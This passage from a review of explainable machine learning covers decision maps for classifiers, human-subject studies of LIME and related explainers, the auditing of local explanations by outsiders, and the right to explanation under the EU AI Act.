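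The first test used three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species, because three dimensions can be drawn in full. For each of six classifiers, a plot showed the true regions, the true boundary and the synthetic inputs used to make the map. In every plot, the synthetic inputs formed a sheet that ran among the data points for the flowers and crossed the true boundary roughly at right angles. The borders on a map are the lines where this sheet crosses the true boundary, and the map contains no information about inputs off the sheet.

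For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data actually vary. They took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many directions accounted for 95% of their spread. The table compares the original data with the synthetic inputs at the same dots:

| Data | Original | DeepView | DBM | SDBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
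| Artificial clusters, 10 dimensions | 9.67 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 2.07 |
| Artificial clusters, 30 dimensions | 26.05 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Artificial clusters, 100 dimensions | 66.13 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 54.01 | 6.85 | 2.94 | 2.02 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.33 | 6.02 | 3.85 | 1.96 |

DeepView preserved the most variation, but still only a small part of it. Its estimated dimension averaged 2.20 over all positions on the map, including those between the dots. The estimate rose as high as 9 near some dots, but fell to about 2 when Wang and Telea examined two such areas with a finer grid. DeepView's sheet is therefore still roughly two-dimensional, though more crumpled than the others.

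This limit can make connected regions look separate. A horizontal slice through an arch shows two separate discs, even though they join higher up. Likewise, the patch of "car" among the ships in the CIFAR-10 demonstration may be connected to the main "car" region through images off the sheet.

The opposite error occurred in the iris experiment, where the decision tree assigned one species to two separate blocks of the input space, but only the DBM map showed them as separate. Classes that look far apart on a map may also meet somewhere off the sheet. Where the sheet folds sharply, neighbouring positions on the map can correspond to very different inputs, so two classes that share a border on the map may have a third between them in the input space.

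A crumpled sheet can also make a simple classifier look complicated. Suppose a classifier predicts class A whenever a certain measurement is above 0.5 and class B otherwise, so its boundary is flat. If the sheet passes through inputs where this measurement is 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the map shows B, A, B and A, with three borders instead of one. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea found this effect in DeepView's maps of the iris data and called such maps "clearly misleading". Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but its map had ragged borders and even disconnected zones.

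### How DeepView compares with other maps

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, tested DeepView, DBM and SDBM on four real data sets with four types of classifier. DeepView did best on news reports described by scores for 5,000 words, where DBM failed, but DBM did best on handwritten digits and SDBM on pictures of clothing.

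On the clothing images, DeepView did about as well as SDBM at the positions of actual data but much worse over the whole map. The whole-map test turns a position into a synthetic input, projects that input back onto the map, and turns the resulting position into a second input. The position passes if both inputs get the same class. DeepView also matched the training data noticeably better than the test data, much as it had on CIFAR-10.

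DeepView's maps were the least smooth of the three, with visible breaks in their borders. DeepView was also up to a thousand times slower. With a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and 5,000 artificial records of 500 features each, it took more than 2.7 hours, while SDBM averaged less than ten seconds. Most of the difference comes from comparing every pair of inputs, which takes about 50 million classifier runs for 5,000 inputs at the default settings. DeepView also failed on grids larger than 150 by 150 positions.

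Wang, Machado and Telea conclude that DeepView is impractical for real data sets, but it seems practical for a user who needs only a few hundred inputs, since the distances then take only a minute or two to compute. However, a map with so few inputs has larger gaps between them, where the background is hardest to check. Colouring a fine grid is also slow with other methods. Wang, Grosu and Telea note in *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models* that the computing time of existing methods grows with the number of positions, so doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples it.

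DeepView's advantage is that its synthetic inputs stay close to the data. In the follow-up by Wang and Telea, they were closer to the originals than those of DBM and SDBM on all five data sets. For handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.029, compared with 0.037 for DBM and 0.053 for SDBM. Wang and Telea nevertheless recommend the smoother methods because the maps are easier to interpret. They judged this by eye, without testing whether users draw better conclusions, and the iris classifiers have smooth boundaries, which favours smooth maps. The recommendation is less convincing for someone looking for small pockets around adversarial examples, because a smooth map whose synthetic inputs lie farther from the data could miss them.

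### Maps based on Shapley values

A fragmented map can make a good classifier look faulty. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) mapped a network that recognised digits in colour photographs with 95.3% accuracy. A conventional map based on the pixels split into small, separate regions, and only 25.3% of the images lay on a background that matched the network's prediction. Two photographs of the same digit can have very different colours, so a layout based on pixels may place them far apart.

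ShapDBM first computes the Shapley values of each image's pixels and then places the images by these values instead of the pixels themselves. Images with similar influential pixels land close together even if their colours differ. The inverse projection still turns each position into an ordinary image, which the network can classify. On the digit photographs, the islands mostly merged into larger regions, and the share of images on a matching background rose to 85.4%. The other two data sets showed no such gain:

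| Data | Network's accuracy | Match, map from pixels | Match, map from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Digits in photographs | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Unlike DeepView, the conventional maps in this comparison did not use the network's predictions for the layout, so the result doesn't show that ShapDBM is better than DeepView. Shapley values also depend on the network, so the method itself produces some of the separation on ShapDBM's maps too.

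For the CIFAR-10 classes, the synthetic images no longer resembled the originals. Watkin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the map then shows how the network behaves farther from the data. But the colours then describe images unlike any the network would normally receive. Computing the Shapley values for the full set of digit photographs took about 21 hours, but a map of 10,000 images took about three hours and matched equally well.

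The map did reveal that the digits 3 and 7 each occupied several regions, which separated bright digits on a dark background from dark digits on a bright one. Watkin and colleagues then applied an edge filter to the images of these two digits and trained a network on the resulting data. Its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the gain in earlier work that had filtered all digits. But this improvement would be misleading if they had used the true labels to choose which test images to filter, because the filter would then reveal that an image showed a 3 or a 7.

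### A sheet that the user can move

*LCIP* (Loss-Controlled Inverse Projection; Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) addresses the geometric limit more directly. It trains one network to store what a projection loses about each input in 16 additional numbers, *z*, and another to rebuild the input from its position and *z*. A third network is trained to predict the position from *z*, and the first is trained to prevent this, so that *z* contains mainly what the position leaves out. For handwritten digits, training against the third network reduced the share of variation in position that *z* could account for from 89% to 1%.

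For a position without a dot, LCIP estimates *z* from the surrounding dots. The user can then select a position *s* and a real input *t*, and pull the sheet at *s* towards *t*. This changes the value of *z* at every position *p* to

*z*(*p*) + α · exp(−‖*p* − *s*‖² / (2σ²)) · (*z*ₜ − *z*ₛ)

Here α sets how far the sheet moves, and a negative α pushes it away from *t*. The setting σ determines how much of the map moves with *s*. At a distance of σ from *s*, the pull is 61% as strong as at *s*.

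In a test with three-dimensional data, Wang, Dennig and colleagues moved the sheet towards a chosen input and then away from it. The map's colours changed to show how the classifier treated inputs on either side of the original sheet. On larger data sets, they combined the synthetic inputs from 50 values of α, which raised the inputs' intrinsic dimension from about 2 to about 3. Each map still shows only one sheet, and three directions are few for data that vary in dozens of directions. They also ran a study with 15 users, but it tested tasks such as making a dog in a picture smile, so whether moving the sheet helps people understand a classifier remains untested.

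### Checks on a finished map

The rings around dots whose predicted class differs from the background are useful, but they appear only at the dots, where the background fits best. On the CIFAR-10 map, they would have marked about one of the 210 images used for the inverse projection, although the background was wrong for one in six held-out images. It is therefore safer to hold back some images, place them on the finished map and mark their mismatches too.

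Other checks cover the space between the dots. Wang, Machado and Telea colour each position by the distance from its synthetic input to the nearest training input. Where the distance is large, the network is classifying an input unlike its training data, so its output is weak evidence of how it classifies real data. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) introduced gradient maps, which show how much the synthetic input changes from one position to the next. A bright line means that the inputs on either side are very different, so a border there may not be a place where two classes meet.

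A user can also check whether a position near a border on the map is close to the classifier's decision boundary. To test this, Wang, Machado and Telea search for the smallest change to the synthetic input that switches its class. If the change they find is large, the position probably only looks close to the boundary. Their search requires the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work for a random forest.

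A user can test whether two patches of the same colour are connected by taking a real input from each and looking for a path between them along which the predicted class never changes. Such a path shows that the patches belong to the same region, but failing to find one proves little because there are infinitely many other paths. The user can start with the straight line between the two inputs, which is easy to check, but should use more steps than DeepView does by default.

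## Do local explanations help people or mislead them?

LIME's inventors tested it with human users as well as on classifiers, and their results are still the best argument for using it. Later experiments have been less encouraging, partly because they set people different tasks. Confirming a suspected flaw in a classifier is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. Predicting the classifier's next output and deciding when to overrule it are different tasks again. None of the studies below tested DeepView.

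### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94.0% of the test posts right. Much of this accuracy came from quirks of the dataset. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and it got only 88.6% of the test posts right. They then tested both classifiers on web pages they had collected, 819 on each subject. The first got 57.3% right, little better than guessing, and the second got 69.0%.

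Anyone who went by test accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online crowd workers which classifier would work better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each compared the two classifiers' explanations of six posts, with at most six words per explanation. Most workers chose correctly. As a group, they did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words one at a time, and better still when submodular pick had selected the posts.

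In a second experiment, crowd workers repaired the flawed classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that seemed unrelated to the subject. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then repeated the process on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. By the end, the workers had removed about 200 words from each classifier, and accuracy on the web pages had risen, although the workers didn't know these pages existed.

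This result is hard to dismiss because the classifiers improved on data that nobody had used to repair them. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from LIME's explanations. No comparison group looked for meaningless words without seeing the explanations, and a worker with a list of the most common words in the posts might also have crossed out "Posting" and "Host".

The third experiment used the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it relied on. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell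 from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and no comparison group answered twice without them. Some students may have changed their minds because they had longer to think, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. These effects seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from 12 to 25. The fall in trust is weaker evidence, because the students never saw a good classifier. A display that made people suspicious of everything would also have lowered their trust. The newsgroup experiment doesn't have this problem, since the workers had to tell a better classifier from a worse one.

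In all three experiments, the flaw was also easy to recognise once it was pointed out. For example, people already know that snow isn't part of a wolf. The ten pictures included the two that revealed the rule, and 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). Their methods included SmoothGrad, which highlights pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names, such as stripes; and influence functions, which find the training images that most affected a prediction. They did not test LIME.

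They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw a classifier that relied on a planted cue, and some received a warning that such cues might exist. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
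| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the flawed classifier. SmoothGrad and TCAV still had some value, because they moved participants from a mild recommendation to a neutral answer for the flawed classifier only. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally. Only participants given both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejection. TCAV works only if the user can name the concept to test.

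Adebayo and colleagues also ran tests without participants. In one, a network that estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays had learned to associate a hospital's tag on the image with the youngest group. Methods that highlight pixels usually pointed to the tag when it was present, but gave little sign of the problem on X-rays without it. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even on images that contained it. The methods also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, which could lead a user to reject a sound classifier.

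LIME would probably have similar difficulties. It can't highlight snow in a picture without snow, and a blur that covers the whole background, like a sepia tone, isn't confined to one patch that LIME could highlight. A user who looks at ordinary predictions may never come across an input that contains the cue. Even a user who does has to recognise the cue as irrelevant, which is easy for snow behind a wolf but may be hard for a faint shadow on an X-ray.

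### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The classifiers were two neural networks, one that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and one that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

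There were two kinds of test:

- **Forward simulation:** Students studied 16 inputs with the network's predictions, and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They studied the same 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** Students saw an input and the network's prediction, and had to say what it would predict for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

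In both tests, students had to guess the network's prediction without seeing an explanation of it, because LIME's output would have revealed the answer. The network also misclassified half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by working out the correct label themselves.

For the census records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Average accuracy without explanations was 71%. For film reviews, the gain was only 1 point (interval about −9 to 11). Four other methods had no clear effect on either kind of data, although one helped in the counterfactual tests. Students practised just as much with those methods, so LIME's gain is unlikely to have come from practice. It could still be luck, because with ten combinations of method and data, there is about a 13% chance that at least one would produce so striking a result even if none of the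 methods worked.

One example shows why LIME may help less with text. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so nothing in its explanation suggested that these changes would matter. LIME finds its weights by deleting words, and deleting "human" may affect the rating quite differently from replacing it with "devoid".

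The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. LIME received some of the highest ratings, averaging 4.8 out of 7 for text and 5.4 for tables. But the ratings didn't predict whether a student would then answer correctly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learned from an explanation.

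Tests of this kind are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations. A high score may then show only that the language model could guess the classifier's answer from the input.

### Deciding when to overrule the classifier

In practice, people need to know whether to follow a classifier's answer. Few need to predict it, because they can see it on the screen. Over-reliance means following advice without checking it, including when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring advice that is right.

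In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed purchases for an online retailer. A variant of a random forest scored each purchase, and the analysts decided the doubtful cases. With only the details of the purchase, they were right 62.0% of the time. When they also saw the forest's score, their accuracy fell to 51.0%. With LIME's explanation added, it was 58.6%, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts liked LIME least of the explainers, possibly because it was repetitive. It used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) found that LIME's features matched the analysts' own concepts of fraud less well than those of two other methods, and suggests the same reason.

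In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as in the retailer's actual reviews, compared with half in the first experiment. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase on to a senior colleague. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It accounted for the size of each purchase and the higher cost of missing a fraud.

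Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each row in the table covers 500 purchases:

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 49% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49% |
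| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 39% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 41% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 39% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 30% |

TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter are both methods for models built from trees. The score made the analysts much faster. None of the real explanations significantly improved the analysts' decisions on any measure, and the fake ones did about as well. LIME had the worst figure for lost revenue, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

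LIME looks better when judged by accuracy, which was highest with it, at 83.2%. But an analyst could have been right about 85% of the time by approving every purchase, and would have caught no fraud.

The analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. They also noticed that something was wrong with the fake explanations and rated them much lower, but this didn't affect how well they decided. Three analysts are too few to show whether explanations help fraud analysts in general. All three also saw the explanations in the same order, with TreeSHAP first and the fakes last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations along the way.

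Larger collections of evidence give broadly similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. However, the comparison of AI help with and without explanations was mostly between different experiments, with different tasks and many kinds of explanation, so it could easily miss a benefit that occurs only in some of them.

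People's own skill at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. For photographs of birds, the AI's accuracy was again 73%, but people alone reached 81%, and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. A list of weights doesn't supply that knowledge, since LIME may highlight sensible words even in a review that the classifier gets wrong.

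Explanations can make it harder for people to judge when the AI is right. In an experiment with explanations written by language models, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but were no more accurate on average. Participants who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

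Explanations have also improved accuracy or helped people rely on the AI at the right times in several studies listed in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). In one study, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and explanations that listed each feature's contribution worked best for people who knew something about the subject. In another, about the stock market, people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when the explanation gave similar cases than when it listed features.

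Participants may also need practice to learn which explanations accompany mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) draws on ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance. Fraud analysts often find out only weeks later, if at all, whether a purchase was fraudulent, so such learning may be slow outside the laboratory.

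If the only aim is accuracy, it may be better not to show people the AI's reasoning. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which a total of 1,423 people received AI advice with explanations, and compared the results with a procedure that collects the person's and the AI's judgements separately and breaks the tie when they differ. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not raise accuracy, while collecting separate judgements raised it by 3 percentage points.

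### False explanations and misread ones

An explanation can mislead people by misrepresenting the classifier, but people can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. A more faithful explainer would solve only the first problem.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found both problems among data scientists. Some participants used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each column. The study did not test LIME. A plot of a GAM's curves shows exactly what the model computes, so any misunderstanding must come from the reader.

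The researchers planted several faults in a set of census records. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average. The models learned that being 38 goes with a high income, and the plots showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists they observed questioned the spike. One GAM user said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

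In this case the plot described the model accurately, but the data was faulty. The user treated a fact about the model as a fact about the world, and took the plot as a reason to believe it. In a survey of 197 other data scientists, one participant approved of a model that associated being widowed with a higher income, because widowed people are "more likely to inherit assets". The model captured only a correlation in the data, and the participant supplied a causal explanation for it.

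People can make the same mistake with LIME's weights. In the flu example, a faithful explanation shows that sneezing raised the model's estimate. A medicine that stopped the sneezing would lower the estimate but wouldn't cure the flu. The mistake is easy to spot here because we know that flu causes sneezing, but it is harder to spot when the explanation concerns income, crime or a rare disease, which is where people most want an explanation.

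Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of false explanations by showing about half of the survey's participants plots with rearranged column names, which made the least important columns appear to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the other participants did. Few people in either group said that anything looked suspicious. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. Some said the charts made the model easy to judge, and others relied on its performance figures and their own experience.

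According to Kaur and colleagues (2024), studies show that ordinary users, like practitioners, misuse these tools and trust them too much. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded users to trust biased models.

### Judging an explanation by its purpose

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments left little room for an explanation to help. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision, after first working out how much improvement is possible. Suppose the best possible decision-maker, using all the details of each case, would be right 90% of the time. If people already reach 85% without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 5 percentage points.

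Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to recognise fake hotel reviews and did badly without help. Highlighting words according to LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). In the other, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Several kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues calculated that these explanations contained almost nothing that participants hadn't already taken into account, so a pilot study without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result.

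The hotel review experiment produced one of the best results for LIME since 2016, but highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). Most of the benefit may therefore have depended little on which words LIME chose, perhaps because any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction, because the explanation is calculated from them and so adds no information about the case. Real people can still benefit, since they overlook things. The proof also assumes that the classifier is fixed and that the decision-maker knows how its outputs relate to the truth. Someone trying to find out how an unfamiliar classifier works doesn't yet know this. LIME has run the classifier on thousands of altered inputs that this person has never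 seen, so its weights can contain information that is new even to a perfect reasoner. This may partly explain why LIME did well when people had to choose or repair a classifier, and badly when fraud analysts had to decide about one purchase at a time.

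## Can an outsider check a local explanation?

Anyone who can run a classifier can test how well an explanation matches it, but a refused loan applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, both from the lender. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that the lender has reason to prefer an explanation nobody can contest, because the applicant could use a revealing one to prove discrimination in court. An employer who screens job applications with software is in the same position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore ask how much applicants could find out by pooling their decisions and explanations, perhaps with the help of a campaign group.

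### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

In this framework, a local explanation for a person *x* consists of a region *R*ₓ that contains *x* and a simple rule *g*ₓ that should give the same decisions as the classifier *f* inside the region. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refuses people who earn less than 20,000 and have missed at least two payments. The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is to refuse them. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, produces explanations of this kind. LIME's rule is a linear model.

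The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

local loss at *x* = Pr[ *g*ₓ(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *R*ₓ ]

The auditor picks a threshold γ, such as 10%. The explainability loss is the share of the population whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few very bad explanations from many mediocre ones. The locality λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers.

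The check works well for large regions. If 5% of applicants fit the lender's description and 10,000 applicants pool their records, about 500 fall in the region. If 50 of these got a loan, the local loss is about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points.

A low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of 0 but explains nothing. A large region can also mislead. Suppose the lender refuses everyone from one district, and everyone who fits the description about income and missed payments happens to live there. The rule is then right for the whole region, although the lender never looked at income.

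LIME's output usually doesn't state the region it applies to, so if a lender sends out only a list of weights, applicants can't check it against one another's records. SHAP falls outside the framework altogether, because its values correspond to no particular region or rule. If the lender also disclosed its scores, applicants could check that the SHAP values add up to the difference between each score and the average, but the lender could invent values that pass this check.

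### Why small regions defeat the check

If a region keeps half of the population on each of 30 independent features, it covers (1/2)³⁰ of the population, or about one person in a billion. A million pooled records would contain on average about 0.001 other people from that region, so the applicant would almost certainly be alone in it, and nobody could use the records to check whether the rule holds for anyone else. LIME's default bins each hold a quarter of the data, so with 15 independent columns, people who share all of an applicant's bins are just as rare. Real columns are correlated, which makes such groups larger, but images and texts have far more than 30 features.

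Records that each come from a different region can't show how errors are distributed among the rules. Suppose 10% of applicants get a decision that contradicts the rule for their region. Every rule may be wrong for 10% of the people it covers, or half of the rules may be wrong for 20% and the other half never wrong. With a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second, but records from different regions look the same in both. Two records from the same region help a little, because both contradict the rule 1% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second.

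Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct pairs of cases that are much harder to tell apart. They let the auditor blur the threshold by a factor of ε₁ and miss the true share by ε₂. If both tolerances are 0.01, the records reveal nothing about which case holds until at least 24 of them fall in the same region. From this construction they derive a lower bound. For any auditor and any locality λ, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of records *n* satisfies

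*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants, which the proof sets to 1/2592 and 8. With both tolerances at 0.01 and a locality of (1/2)³⁰, 7.8 million records are not enough.

The theorem assumes a random sample of records, both tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and λ below ε₂². It also excludes populations in which many people have identical values on every feature. One finely measured feature, such as weight, is enough to meet this condition.

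The upper bound describes an auditor who splits the records into two groups and uses one to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this auditor needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records. The first term provides enough explanations to test, and the second puts enough people in each region. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, ε₂ is 0.05 and every region covers at least a tenth of the population, the total is on the order of 100,000. If regions cover one person in a billion, it is about ten trillion, far more than there are people.

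The lower bound is a worst case. The explainer in the proof tells everyone in a region that the classifier accepts people like them, even those the classifier refused, and no sensible lender would do that. But this hardly helps the applicants, because if each explanation agrees with its recipient's decision, as most would, no one can detect a false rule from an isolated record.

It is less certain that real explanations have such small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which a population lies on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. They expect explanations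 for images to have similarly small regions, since weights fitted to one photograph are unlikely to classify others well, but they didn't measure this. They accept that Anchors can produce checkable explanations for tables with few columns, so their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations is too strong for a simple credit score, though plausible for images and other inputs with many features.

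In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) support the result for rules that give everyone in a region the same decision. They show that the number of records needed to estimate the average decision in each region grows almost in proportion to the number of separate regions that contain both accepted and refused people. This is true even for an auditor who knows the classifier exactly, because the average also depends on which people are in the region.

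### Auditors who can ask questions

These limits apply to auditors who see only the decisions and explanations for a sample of people. An auditor who can submit invented applications can test any region, however small. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) show in *XAudit* that if the auditor draws *n* applicants from inside the region, the chance of misjudging the rule's accuracy by Δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Δ²*n*). So 738 queries are enough to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the region covers half the population or one person in a billion. However, the auditor must know what real applicants in the region look like, and if there are almost none, the invented ones may be unrealistic.

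An auditor who suspects discrimination may do better to ignore the explanations. She can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether the decisions differ. If the decisions differ for 1% of all such pairs, testing 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. *XAudit* recommends this kind of test over checking Anchors explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

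But honest explanations can save a lot of work. In one experiment, the auditor wanted to know whether a decision tree with 1,158 nodes used gender to predict people's income. The auditor needed 10 queries on average when each answer came with the path through the tree, compared with 160 for random testing.

Queries can't reveal whether the lender answers the auditor from a different model than the one it uses for customers. The lender could hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer instead. ExpProof, the system by Yadav and colleagues, uses cryptography for the same purpose:

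1. The lender publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. The applicant sends a random number, which helps determine LIME's perturbations, so the lender can't pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but discloses nothing more about the weights.
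4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

For networks with two layers of 16 units and 300 perturbations per explanation, it took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it. Large networks would presumably take much longer.

A valid proof means that LIME returns this explanation for this model. The explanation still has all of LIME's faults. Once the lender has committed to LIME's settings, it can't change them from one applicant to the next, but it could initially choose settings that make its model look good. ExpProof also doesn't stop a lender from training a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations.

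### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas lists employment among the other high-risk fields in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

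The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page does not list Article 86 as an exception. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. For credit and employment, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation therefore already exists on paper, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before that date.

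The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a private lender that keeps its old scoring system may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The applicant might still have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right, and AlgoSoc expects in a commentary that it will remain secondary to the GDPR.

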